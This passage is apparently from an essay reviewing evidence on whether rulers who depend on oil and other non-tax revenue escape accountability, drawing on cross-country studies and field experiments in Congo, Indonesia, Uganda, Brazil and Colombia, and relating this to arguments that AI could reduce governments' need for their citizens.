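Most of these accounts begin with a ruler who needs something and gives up power to get it. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis 2015) argues that England's Parliament grew out of royal strength. Parliament had existed since the thirteenth century, so the conflicts of the seventeenth could not have created it. Representation began as a duty to the king and became a right much later. Medieval kings ordered great landowners to attend and could punish those who stayed away without permission. They also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full legal powers, so that nobody at home could later reject a tax that a representative had accepted. The towns and counties had to pay their representatives' expenses, which for a knight could be double his daily wage for military service.

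Boucoyannis argues that the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 were reacting to a state that had already taken enormous sums from them. Only two of the charter's 63 articles concerned taxation, and later versions left both out. Kings promised to respect the charter when they wanted money, but by 1400 Parliament had asked them to reconfirm it forty times. She concludes that Parliament was mostly trading taxes for promises that kings later broke.

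In France and Castile, kings were too weak to tax the nobility and had to bargain with towns and local communities. Castile's assembly of 1295 included representatives of 130 towns. But nobles who paid no tax had little reason to defend an assembly that set taxes, and the towns could not resist the Crown alone. English kings, by contrast, taxed the most powerful people in the country, which gave those people a reason to unite and control the Crown. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Boucoyannis adds that the Crown had also made many subjects lend it money, which gave them an interest in taxes high enough to repay the loans.

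Michael Herb's *Taxation and Representation* (2003) raises a different objection, based on who collected the tax. Kings with few officials needed assemblies of local notables to approve taxes and help collect them from their neighbours. Modern rulers have tax offices and payroll deductions, so they can tax without an assembly's help. This would explain why many authoritarian governments have taxed heavily without giving their citizens a voice. China, for example, collects large taxes without holding competitive national elections.

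Both objections weaken the claim that a ruler's need for taxes is enough to produce representation. They do less to weaken the fear that existing democracies would suffer if they stopped needing their citizens' taxes. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining can preserve and extend rights once institutions are in place, as they are in today's democracies. She also expects people to demand more from a government that already taxes them effectively, which fits the results of a tax experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If Herb is right, however, citizens lost much of their power over tax collection long before AI, and democracy still survived in many countries.

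### Whether votes and courts need other support

Votes have some power of their own. Retired people do not work or serve in the army, and in many countries they pay less tax than workers, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But retired people vote alongside millions of people who do work, pay taxes and serve. There has never been a large democracy in which hardly any voters did these things.

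Slobodan Milošević tried to stay in power after he lost the presidential election of September 2000 in Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. Miners at Kolubara, whose coal fuelled about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike. Police came to break the strike but gave way when thousands of people arrived to support the miners. On 5 October a huge crowd stormed the parliament building in Belgrade, and most of the police did not use their weapons. Milošević conceded the next day. The election had shown Milošević's opponents how many they were and given them a common demand, but it took a strike and disobedient police to enforce the result.

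Courts also rely on others to carry out their decisions. The early Stuart kings dismissed two chief justices who had ruled against them, and judges became secure only after 1688, when Parliament could protect them. In ordinary times officials obey courts out of habit and because they expect everyone else to. Such habits may last for generations after the conditions that produced them have gone. But North and Weingast argue that a constitution is secure only while the main parties have an incentive to respect it. If they are right, a democracy could keep its elections and judges for years after citizens had lost most of their other power, and the weakness could become apparent only when a leader ignored an election result or a court ruling.

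### What AI could replace

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken several of these kinds of power at once. They focus on what citizens contribute through taxes, the security forces and the legal system. They rely on reasoning about incentives and a few historical parallels, because no state has yet made the change they describe.

Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states opened schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, a need that AI would reduce. Unions would also lose influence if employers could replace strikers with AI. AI could replace soldiers who might mutiny, and it might let a government predict a protest and break it up before it grew.

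They argue that many officials and judges now use their own judgment to write, interpret and enforce the law, so a ruler who wants to abuse it needs many of them to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, fewer people would be in a position to object. The law might also become too complicated for citizens to use without AI. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones.

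Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with oppression. It could cost less than human officials and reduce petty corruption, and a country that refused it might fall behind its rivals. A ruler might also like AI officials because they could not build a following of their own.

The claim about soldiers and police has the clearest historical support, since rulers have fallen when their forces refused to obey and survived when they found replacements. The claim about taxes depends on studies of oil states and a disputed reading of European history. The claim about law has hardly any precedent. All three also assume that AI would obey whoever was in power. Its makers could design it to refuse unlawful orders, but much would then depend on who decided which orders it should refuse.

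## Whether oil income keeps rulers in power

If citizens have power because rulers need their taxes, work and military service, then rulers who get their income from oil should be harder to remove. Political scientists have tested this prediction on large sets of countries since 2001. Most of their studies support it for dictatorships, but a substantial minority do not. The disagreement is largely about which countries and years to compare.

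### Oil, income and democracy

In the first influential test, published in 2001, Ross found that countries that exported more oil were less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. He found a similar pattern for exports of other minerals, but not for exports of farm products. Later research has not confirmed the pattern for other minerals.

Studies of oil and dictatorship usually hold income constant, because richer countries tend to be more democratic. They therefore compare Kuwait with countries about as rich, most of which are democracies. In *No Representation Without Taxation?* (2005), Michael Herb asked what oil states would have been like without oil. Kuwait would probably have been poor, and many poor countries are dictatorships too. When Herb recalculated national income without resource wealth, the link between oil and dictatorship disappeared.

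Suppose that each doubling of income adds 5 points to a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale, and that oil directly lowers the score by 15. If oil also makes the country eight times richer, its income doubles three times, which adds 15 points and cancels the loss. A study that compared the country only with equally rich ones would measure the 15-point loss but not the gain from higher income.

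Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad estimated the two effects by another method and found that the direct harm was larger than the indirect benefit. Ross thinks the question is hard to settle, because oil has clearly made Saudi Arabia much richer but may not have done the same for Nigeria. The indirect benefit also exists only if higher income makes countries more democratic. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, found no good evidence that it does.

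### Two centuries of data

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) raised the more basic objection that unmeasured differences between countries could explain such results. The Saudi monarchy, for example, is older than the Saudi oil industry. They therefore used country fixed effects and collected data going back to 1800 for some measures.

They first plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical models, some covering 163 countries, also gave no evidence that resource income harmed democracy, and many suggested that it had made countries slightly more democratic.

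Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's published data. They pointed out that most of the two centuries it covers contain no information about oil. No country produced any before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person a year (in 2007 dollars), compared with 49 by 2006.

Foreign companies kept much of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that host governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money to spend, the protection should appear only after this change.

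Andersen and Ross calculated how often dictatorships became democracies in an average year, using oil income thresholds of $100 and then $500 per person.

| Period | Under $100 | $100 or more | Under $500 | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with less than $100 of oil income per person had a 56% chance of becoming a democracy during the 22 years. Above $100 the chance was 29%, and above $500 it was 15%. Ross's 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, similarly reports that states with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic from 1960 to 1979, but that after 1979 states without oil were almost three times as likely to do so.

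The rate at which dictatorships became democracies hardly changed after 1980 for oil producers as a whole, although it fell by more than half among the largest. In the rest of the world it doubled, as dictatorships collapsed in Latin America, Eastern Europe and elsewhere. Andersen and Ross believe that oil money helped rulers to survive this period. But some of the collapses had causes unrelated to oil. Several East European countries, which happened to have little oil, became democratic after the Soviet Union stopped propping up their governments. Andersen and Ross partly account for this by including in their models measures of how far democracy had spread in each region and in the world. They concede that the data on nationalisation are too poor to prove that it caused the change.

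They also thought that Haber and Menaldo had misread the 53 national histories. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil progressed much faster, so the oil states' gains don't show that oil did nothing to hold back democracy.

The estimated effect depends heavily on the model and on the year the effect is assumed to begin. In one model with country fixed effects, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins after 1984. Even within oil-rich dictatorships, oil income would explain only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores. Andersen and Ross think such models understate the effect because they average dictatorships with democracies, where oil seems to matter less.

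Later work by Joseph Wright and colleagues supports their dating. According to Ross, it showed that oil wealth deterred moves to democracy between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. Wright and colleagues also found that a crucial part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 dictatorships, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic.

Menaldo later argued that weak states turn to oil, but Ross replies that investors avoid badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do, so without an oil curse, dictatorships should produce less oil than democracies. This is a good defence of studies that measure oil income per person, but not of those that measure oil as a share of the economy.

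### Why levels and yearly changes give different answers

Several studies have found that a rise in oil income does not make a country less democratic in the years that follow. This could be true even if oil keeps dictators in power.

Suppose a dictatorship receives $7,000 of oil income per person in good years and $3,000 in bad ones, but saves enough in the good years to spend $5,000 every year. Salaries, subsidies and police budgets stay the same, and so does the ruler's hold on power. A researcher will therefore find that oil has no effect when comparing the country's good years with its bad ones, but a large effect when comparing it with a similar country that has no oil and whose ruler fell when he could not pay his officials.

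Most oil states have savings funds of this kind, and many borrow heavily when prices fall. A ruler may also need several years of high income to build a system for handing out money. A country that already scores close to zero for democracy when it strikes oil cannot fall much further, so the only effect oil could have there would be to prevent a move towards democracy that would otherwise have happened.

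The theory of the rentier state is about lasting differences in oil income, so comparing levels of income tests it more directly than comparing yearly changes. Studies that include both tend to find that high oil income hinders democracy, while short-term increases have no consistent effect. But Haber and Menaldo's objection applies to comparisons of levels, because two countries with different amounts of oil usually differ in other ways too. Studying yearly changes within one country avoids much of that problem but tests for short-term effects, which the theory does not predict.

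### What governments actually receive

Most researchers measured the value of the oil a country produced, although the theory concerns the money its government gets. Official statistics measured that money poorly because they often counted an oil company's corporate tax as tax revenue and its royalties as non-tax revenue, even though a ruler can spend either without asking citizens for anything. Prichard and colleagues used a new dataset that counted both as non-tax revenue and covered most of the world from 1990 to 2010. Nearly all the variation in non-tax revenue came from natural resources.

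In an otherwise average developing country, a dictatorship with non-tax revenue of 2% of national income had a 4.2% chance of becoming a democracy in any one year. The chance was 1.6% at 10% of national income and 0.44% at 20%. Over ten years, these rates amount to chances of about 35%, 15% and 4%. The 0.44% estimate is imprecise and could be as high as 1.3%, but that would still be less than a third of 4.2%.

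These estimates do not fully control for constant differences between countries. When Prichard and colleagues used country fixed effects, they had to drop every country that had not switched between dictatorship and democracy during those two decades. That left 29 countries and excluded almost all the major oil producers. The estimated effect was about as large as before, but it could have been due to chance. This method also leaves out dictatorships that never changed, which may be where oil has protected rulers best.

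*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Anar Ahmadov, 2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies. Ross reports that Ahmadov found a robust, nontrivial negative effect of oil on democracy. Combining studies reduces the risk of being misled by one unusual result, but it does not remove faults that the studies share, and many of them use the same countries and democracy scores.

### Differences between regions and institutions

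Smith and Waldner (2021) argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that researchers have mistaken events in one region for a worldwide pattern. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, while those of the Middle East have remained firmly autocratic. Most African producers made some progress towards democracy and then stalled. In South-East Asia, some dictatorships fell, as in Indonesia, and others survived. They attribute these differences to the institutions each dictatorship had built and the groups that supported it.

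Smith and Waldner think any oil curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it may only appear to exist because of which states survived. Suppose there were once ten small sheikhdoms, all autocratic. Larger neighbours absorbed the five without oil, while oil wealth and foreign protection kept the other five independent. A list of today's countries would include the five autocracies with oil and none of the sheikhdoms without it, so oil would appear to go with autocracy even if it had no effect on how anyone ruled. When they correct for this kind of bias, they no longer find a curse.

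The Gulf monarchies probably make the worldwide pattern look stronger than it is, but they don't seem to explain all of it. Prichard and colleagues repeated their analysis without the Middle East and North Africa, and again without countries of fewer than a million people. Their findings barely changed, though the effects were slightly weaker without the main oil regions. By Ross's count, Russia, Angola and Gabon, all far from the Gulf, also had plenty of oil and no transition to democracy between 1960 and 2008.

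In Latin America, dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil, according to work by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. This is harder to reconcile with a general curse. Dunning's explanation, like Acemoglu and Robinson's model, starts with the rich fearing that voters will tax them. In a very unequal country, oil gives a new democratic government money it would otherwise have to raise from the rich, so they have less reason to resist democracy. Where inequality is low, Dunning expects oil to hinder democracy.

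Strong institutions might also prevent rulers from using oil money to stay in office. Comparing institutions across countries is difficult, so *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) examines 939 municipalities in Brazil over four elections between 2000 and 2012. A fixed formula divides royalties from offshore wells according to a municipality's population and its position along the coast. Because mayors control neither, and the wells are too far out to sea to bring much work to most towns, municipalities received the windfall almost as if at random.

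About 30% of mayors won re-election. A large rise in royalties increased a mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points in municipalities that had collected relatively little tax before the windfall. The rise made no clear difference where tax collection had been strong. With the extra money, mayors in the municipalities that had collected less tax hired more public employees and spent more on administration and campaigning. Voter turnout also rose there.

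Bhavnani and colleagues treat tax collection as a sign of strong institutions in general, including those that can expose a mayor who misuses money. They got a similar result when they instead counted the local councils that oversee schools, planning and public security, though they advise caution because the oil money may have affected the councils. Their findings resemble those of Masi and colleagues on tax systems. But a Brazilian mayor has no army and cannot serve more than two terms in a row. The Brazilian study shows how a windfall can help an elected politician, but it doesn't show whether strong institutions would withstand a national ruler who controlled the police.

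### Dictatorships and democracies

The best evidence shows that oil helps existing dictatorships last. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, also fear for democracies, but the evidence that oil windfalls endanger democracies is much weaker. Some of the studies Ross reviews conclude that oil makes democracies more stable, and others that it makes no difference. A smaller group suggests that oil strengthens rich democracies with good institutions and endangers poor ones with bad institutions. Venezuela was a democracy for four decades while oil paid for much of its government, and then became a dictatorship that still depended on oil.

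Prichard and colleagues estimated that a democracy's yearly risk of becoming a dictatorship was about 1% when non-tax revenue was 2% of national income, and about 2% when it was 20%. Chance could explain a difference that small. They found a larger difference when they looked at the share of revenue from ordinary taxes. The yearly risk was less than 1% where taxes supplied nine-tenths of revenue and about 7% where they supplied a fifth.

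A democracy that raised only a fifth of its revenue from ordinary taxes would be close to what Drago and Laine fear, but hardly any have existed. Of the 29 countries that got less than 60% of their revenue from ordinary taxes, only Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela were democracies on average between 1990 and 2010. The 7% figure is therefore very uncertain. A government that collects little tax may also be fragile for other reasons.

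Windfalls can also help elected politicians stay in office without ending elections. Ross lists seven studies of regions and towns in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States, all of which found that windfalls kept local officials in office longer. He says that whether this stabilises or undermines democracy is partly a matter of interpretation. Democracy is working if voters re-elect a governor because oil money has paid for good schools. But if they re-elect him because he has put their relatives on the payroll, they may find it hard to vote him out when the schools get worse.

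### Oil and other minerals

Petroleum, including natural gas, is the only resource that researchers have consistently linked with less democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Silje Aslaksen found that petroleum and diamonds from kimberlite, a volcanic rock, helped dictators stay in office. Diamonds from riverbeds and several other minerals could shorten a dictator's time in power.

Mining diamonds from kimberlite rock takes heavy machinery at a few sites, which a government can guard and tax, while anyone with a shovel can look for diamonds in a riverbed. The contrast suggests that a resource protects a ruler only if he can easily take the income from it, which would also explain why oil mattered more after governments seized it from foreign companies. The amount of income may matter too, since oil and gas make up more than 90% of the world's trade in minerals, and few countries earn nearly as much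 from copper or gold. Ross says nobody has carefully tested the explanations for why resources differ in their effects.

Whether a rent protects a ruler therefore depends partly on who receives it. Land in central London brings in enormous rents, but they go to many private owners, and the British government gets only what it can tax.

### How oil money could protect a ruler

Beblawi thought low taxation made citizens less demanding, which is the explanation closest to the argument about AI. McGuirk's African surveys fit this explanation. Where resource income rose, people thought tax enforcement was laxer and expressed less demand for democracy.

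Rulers can also spend oil money on patronage, handing out jobs, contracts and benefits in return for support. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, salaries and benefits, along with 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry. The rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, who had far less oil money per person, lost power within weeks of the first large protests. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had plenty of oil and lost power too, but only after months of war in which NATO aircraft bombed his forces.

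Rulers may spend some of the oil money on soldiers and police, to pay for repression or to keep them loyal. Wright and colleagues found that increases in oil wealth helped dictatorships resist rivals who wanted to set up dictatorships of their own. Researchers who count only changes from dictatorship to democracy would miss this effect, because a successful coup often replaces one dictator with another.

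Oil also makes office more valuable, so a ruler has more reason to hold on to it. Suppose a ruler gets $1 billion a year from being in power, and could spend $100 million on security to reduce his yearly risk of losing office by 4 percentage points. The lower risk is worth $40 million to him in the first year, so he might not bother. If oil raises the value of office to $5 billion a year, the same reduction is worth $200 million, and he will pay.

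But a greater prize also gives rivals more reason to try to seize it, so this explanation does not clearly predict that rulers will last longer. A greater prize may also change who runs for office. When the world prices of local minerals rose in parts of India, sitting politicians did better, and so did candidates with criminal records. Those minerals were not oil, so the contrast between oil and other resources may be weaker in local politics than in national politics.

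Guyana shows how hard it is to judge from one country whether oil income keeps rulers in power. It began producing oil in December 2019, and its government lost an election the following March. Officials tried to declare a false result, and the president gave up power only in August, after a recount, court rulings and pressure from abroad. The prospect of controlling the oil money may have made both parties fight harder. But Guyana already had a long history of disputed elections between parties with different ethnic support, and the government did eventually leave.

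Whether low taxes or high spending protects a ruler matters for the argument about AI. If low taxes protect the ruler, an oil state could restore some accountability by taxing its citizens, but if spending does, taxing them might change little while the ruler still had the oil money. Prichard and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. Non-tax revenue was generally associated with less democracy, but the amount of ordinary tax a country collected had no consistent link with democracy.

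Prichard and colleagues warn against concluding that taxation has no effect. People may take years to respond to a tax, and a government may give them a say first so that it can tax them more later. Either would be hard to detect in yearly data. Oil states also tend to cut taxes and raise spending at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing countries.

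## Whether taxpayers hold governments to account more than other citizens do

An experimenter can separate the effect of taxes from the effect of spending by taxing some people but not their neighbours and comparing how the two groups behave. Such experiments test the citizens' side of premise 3, which is whether people demand more from a government that taxes them. Studies of towns in Brazil and Colombia show whether governments spend tax money better than windfall revenue.

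### A property tax in Kananga

Kananga is a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the poorest countries in the world. In 2015 the national government split the old provinces, and the one governed from Kananga lost a territory rich in diamonds. The province's revenue fell by 40%, according to the finance minister. The governor then decided to collect a property tax that had long been law but that hardly anyone paid.

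Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* compares 356 neighbourhoods, some of which the government chose at random for visits from tax collectors in 2016. The collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on the wall of each house and asked for the money on the spot. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly a day's income for the typical household. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves to pay. In both groups, one property in five received a flier about the tax, so news of the campaign alone could not explain a difference between them.

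The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%, and the tax came to supply almost 5% of the province's revenue. The country is not a democracy, so Weigel measured political participation by two activities other than voting. The provincial government invited residents to meetings with the finance minister, and it let them drop anonymous evaluations of its work into a box in the city centre. In neighbourhoods without the campaign, 16% of the people surveyed did at least one of these things. The campaign raised that share by 5 percentage points, or 31%.

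Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting transport and lost time. Participation was measured about 4 to 13 months after the collectors worked in a neighbourhood, and the effect was no smaller after longer gaps.

This is the best evidence that taxation makes people more demanding. But if 16% would have taken part without the campaign and 21% did so after it, about three quarters of the participation in the taxed neighbourhoods did not depend on the tax.

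### Being registered and having paid

In Kananga, paying the tax made no visible difference to whether people took part. Within the taxed neighbourhoods, households that the collectors had registered were about 4 percentage points more likely to take part than households they had missed. But registered households that paid were no more likely to take part than those that did not. Of those who took part, 86% had avoided the tax, close to the share of all owners who had avoided it.

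Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, because people who have been told to pay a tax but haven't yet paid it can withhold the money. At the meetings, about a third of residents' comments tied taxes to better government. One resident asked why people in his district should pay "when the roads are in such disastrous condition". Merchants in Bates and Lien's model bargain similarly with a king.

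Weigel argues that if people were only bargaining, those who had already paid would have stayed at home, but they came. This objection seems weak to me as he presents it, because the tax is due every year and they could still refuse to pay the next time.

The campaign may also have persuaded residents that the government was worth talking to. People in the taxed neighbourhoods came to believe that the government knew more about taxpayers, collected more tax and lost less to theft. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, interpret the experiment mainly this way. But people visited several times by collectors took part no more than people visited once. Residents of untaxed neighbourhoods who lived near taxed ones, and could have seen the collectors at work, took part no more than those farther away.

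The evidence about registration is weaker than the evidence about the campaign as a whole, because the neighbourhoods that collectors visited were chosen at random but the houses they missed were not. Weigel thinks collectors missed houses mostly because they got lost. When he tried to correct for other reasons, his estimates became too imprecise to settle the matter.

If the bargaining explanation is right, a register that a state uses only to hand out money would not have the same effect. Saudi Arabia registered about ten million people for household payments in 2017, but being on the list gave them nothing to withhold from the state.

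### A pretend tax in Indonesia

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) describes an experiment with 1,863 people in 93 villages in Blora, a farming district on Java, in the months before a district election. Blora got most of its budget from the central government and expected more revenue from oil and gas. Canvassers visited participants at home and paid them for their time. Half received 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40. The canvasser then took back 4,000 as a pretend tax, and showed them a district budget in which taxes supplied 40% of the revenue. The other half received 10,000 rupiah untaxed, so that both groups ended up with the same amount, and saw a budget in which windfalls supplied 80% of the revenue.

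A random half of each group also learned how the district had spent its budget in 2008. About 30% had gone on services and programmes for citizens, but people had guessed about 55%. At the end, everyone received a postcard on which they could ask the government to do better or say that they were satisfied. To return it, they had to walk to a mailbox that was ten minutes away on average.

| | Windfall group | Tax group |
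|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about the budget, without spending information | 73% | 77% |
| Wanted to learn more about the budget, with spending information | 79% | 85% |
| Net criticism by postcard, without spending information | 71 | 77 |
| Net criticism by postcard, with spending information | 78 | 75 |

Net criticism is the percentage of people who asked for better government minus the percentage who said they were satisfied. Without the spending information, the tax group was 6 points more critical than the windfall group. The information eliminated this difference because it made the windfall group more critical but not the tax group. The groups still differed in how much they wanted to learn about the budget. About 78% of each group returned the postcard, so the tax did not make more people act.

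In the published version, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Paler concludes that people in the windfall group cared just as much about misused money once they knew about it. This is encouraging for countries that depend on windfalls, because publishing the accounts is easier than creating a tax system. Other researchers reran the analysis and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications.

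Here too, losing money seems to have mattered little. People in the tax group did not take more risks to win back what they had lost, as people who feel a loss often do. The tax did change how they saw the budget. On average, they thought that 38% of the district's revenue came from taxes, against 10% in the windfall group, and they were 4 percentage points more likely to say that the money belonged to citizens. But they felt no more able than the windfall group to make the government do what they wanted. This fits poorly with the bargaining explanation, although the tax was only pretend, so they had no real payments to withhold.

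### Games with money that people had earned

Lucy Martin found more support for the idea that losing money matters. In her laboratory games in Uganda, one player, the leader, controlled a common fund, and another, the citizen, could pay to punish the leader for keeping too much of it. According to *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (2016), taxing citizens made them 12% more willing to punish, and the increase was 30% among those with the most real-life experience of paying tax. *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, a summary by IPA, the research organisation that ran the games, gives the overall increase as 13% and the number of participants as 371, all from Kampala.

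Martin's explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. Suppose a loss hurts twice as much as a missed gain of the same size, and people will pay a fee of 5 to punish a leader who has hurt them by more than 5. A woman earns 10 and pays 4 in tax, which the leader pockets. Her neighbour starts with 6, and the leader pockets 4 of oil company money that could have gone to him. Both now have 6, and the leader has stolen 4 in each case. The woman pays the fee because her loss of 4 hurts as much as missing a gain of 8, while her neighbour has missed a gain of only 4 and does not pay.

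In *Accountability and taxation*, the economist Ingrid Hoem Sjursen tested which features of a tax produce this reaction. She reports that taxation raised the demand for accountability when people had both earned the money and held it before the government took it. A rentier state might try to make its citizens feel like taxpayers by paying everyone an allowance and then taxing part of it back, but they would have received that money without earning it.

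Games of this kind isolate a motive very well, but they remove most of what makes politics difficult. The player knows exactly what the leader took and can punish him at once, for a known price, without anyone else's help.

### No difference in Ghana and Uganda

The clearest evidence against the theory comes from Ghana and Uganda, where researchers expected to find support for it. In *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2019) ran identical experiments on representative samples in both countries. They varied whether the money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and gave people a chance to take action to monitor how the government used it. About half did so, whatever the source. Members of parliament in both countries also expected to face the same pressure regardless of the source.

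People cared about public money whether or not it came from their taxes. This is a problem for the theory of the rentier state, which predicts that citizens will stay quiet about money they did not pay in.

It is also compatible with Martin's games, even though both took place in Uganda. Her players had just watched someone take their earnings, whereas most Ugandans pay tax mainly through the price of what they buy. De la Cuesta and his co-authors suggest that value added tax is hidden well enough to blur the difference between taxes and other revenue. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, by de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, adds that countries relying more on indirect taxes, which sellers collect as part of the price, tend to have less accountable governments than those relying on direct taxes such as income tax.

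Weigel points out that everyone a tax collector visits may demand more from the government, although only a few of them pay. A property tax can therefore create a lot of political pressure while raising little revenue. He suspects that this is one reason many undemocratic governments prefer taxes on trade and consumption. When Saudi Arabia returned to taxation in 2018, it also chose a consumption tax, value added tax, and did not tax wages.

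### Whether the money feels like one's own

The proposed way to reconcile these results is budget ownership, citizens' feeling that public money is theirs whether or not they paid it in. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this feeling sets people's expectations. A citizen who thinks the oil money is hers expects a clinic from it and is angry when there is none, but if she thinks it belongs to the president, she expects nothing and has no reason to complain. On this view, the feeling of ownership matters more than the source of the money, and although taxes usually create it more strongly than windfalls do, people can also feel it about oil money.

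The theory explains the equal results in Ghana and Uganda if people there already felt that all public money was theirs. It also fits Blora, where the pretend tax changed people's beliefs about the budget more than their feelings about the payment. Politicians seem to understand that a sense of ownership matters. De la Cuesta and colleagues note that President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda has called the country's reserves "my oil".

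De la Cuesta and colleagues tested the theory in laboratory games where a leader divided a common fund and a citizen could pay to punish him. Citizens who felt that the fund was theirs punished stingy leaders more often. Those who were told that part of a windfall belonged to them punished its misuse about as much as the misuse of taxes. The researchers also report that similar messages made people more willing to hold leaders to account in a survey experiment with a representative sample of Ugandans.

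Alvarado and colleagues describe the Ugandan survey less favourably. They report that the messages raised feelings of ownership but had no significant effect on behaviour across the whole sample. An effect appeared only among people who doubted their own political influence. This is weak evidence, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect in one of them by chance.

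One experiment took place in Peruvian villages whose local governments receive a share of mining fees. Researchers told villagers about the municipal budget, described it as coming from either local taxes or mining, and tried to strengthen the feeling that it belonged to them. That feeling grew only slightly, and only among villagers who were told the money came from taxes and who said they paid at least two kinds of tax. These villagers became more likely to say they would monitor their local government, but not more likely to do anything that took effort, such as taking part in local politics or acting against a mayor who did badly.

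Among the villagers who sent their mayor a message, those who had heard that the budget came from taxes were more likely to ask for something for themselves or their own group. People who feel that the budget is theirs may want their share of it more than honest government. This would not show up in experiments that count every demand on a politician as a gain for accountability.

So budget ownership plausibly explains why some people care about oil money and others do not, but nobody has shown that a message can create a strong enough sense of ownership to change how a government behaves. Regular payments to citizens, such as dividends from an oil fund, might create a stronger sense of ownership than a few sentences from a canvasser.

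### What towns did with the money

Citizens don't always get what they demand, so it also matters how governments spend each kind of revenue. The best evidence comes from Brazil and Colombia, because their rules send extra money to some towns but not to similar ones.

Brazil's federal government divides a large fund among municipalities according to population brackets. A town that grows from 10,188 inhabitants to 10,189, for example, becomes entitled to about a third more. *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), by Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues, compared towns just above and just below these thresholds. Federal auditors, who had picked towns by lottery, found more corruption where the grants were larger. A 10% increase in grants raised the share of towns with corruption by several percentage points. Mayors of towns with larger grants were also more likely to win re-election,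 and their challengers had less education.

Oil royalties had similarly disappointing results in Brazil. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), by Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels, found that town governments with oil royalties reported spending much more on schools, housing and other services. Household surveys and official records showed far smaller improvements, and in some areas none. Some of the money had evidently gone elsewhere, and an earlier version of the paper found that mayors of towns with very large oil output appeared more often in reports of alleged crimes.

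Lucie Gadenne compared grants with taxes in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017). Brazil's development bank lent municipalities money to modernise their tax offices, and municipalities joined the programme at different times. Their tax revenue rose by roughly a tenth over several years, and they spent the increase on more and better school buildings and equipment. Larger federal grants, which mayors could spend just as freely, had no effect on local infrastructure.

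Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, found the same contrast in Colombia, where property tax depends on an official register of land values. When the authorities update the register, a town's tax revenue rises for reasons unrelated to how well its mayor governs. Martínez compared these increases with increases in oil royalties. Extra tax revenue improved local public services, but according to Alvarado and colleagues, royalties did not. They list his work among the studies linking windfalls in Latin America to more corruption or patronage.

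These four studies agree with one another more closely than the experiments on individuals do, but they do not show that pressure from taxpayers caused the difference. Royalties rise and fall with the oil price, while property tax comes in every year. A mayor can hire teachers with steady revenue, but if the money might vanish next year, it is more sensible to spend it on a one-off project such as repaving the square. A researcher who counts only teachers would then find no benefit from the windfall. Unstable revenue explains the results for the Brazilian grants less easily, since those grants are fairly steady. Another problem is that the towns Gadenne studied chose to join the programme, and a mayor who wants a better tax office may also want better schools. She reduced this problem by comparing towns that joined early with towns that joined later.

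Windfalls replace local taxes in some places but not in others. Brigitte Castaneda found that after Colombia changed the law on sharing out royalties, towns that lost money collected more tax, though not enough to make up the loss, and towns that gained money collected less. But *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior*, which compares neighbouring districts in Indonesia, reports that those with new resource revenue spent more without lowering local taxes.

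### Starting a tax and abolishing taxation

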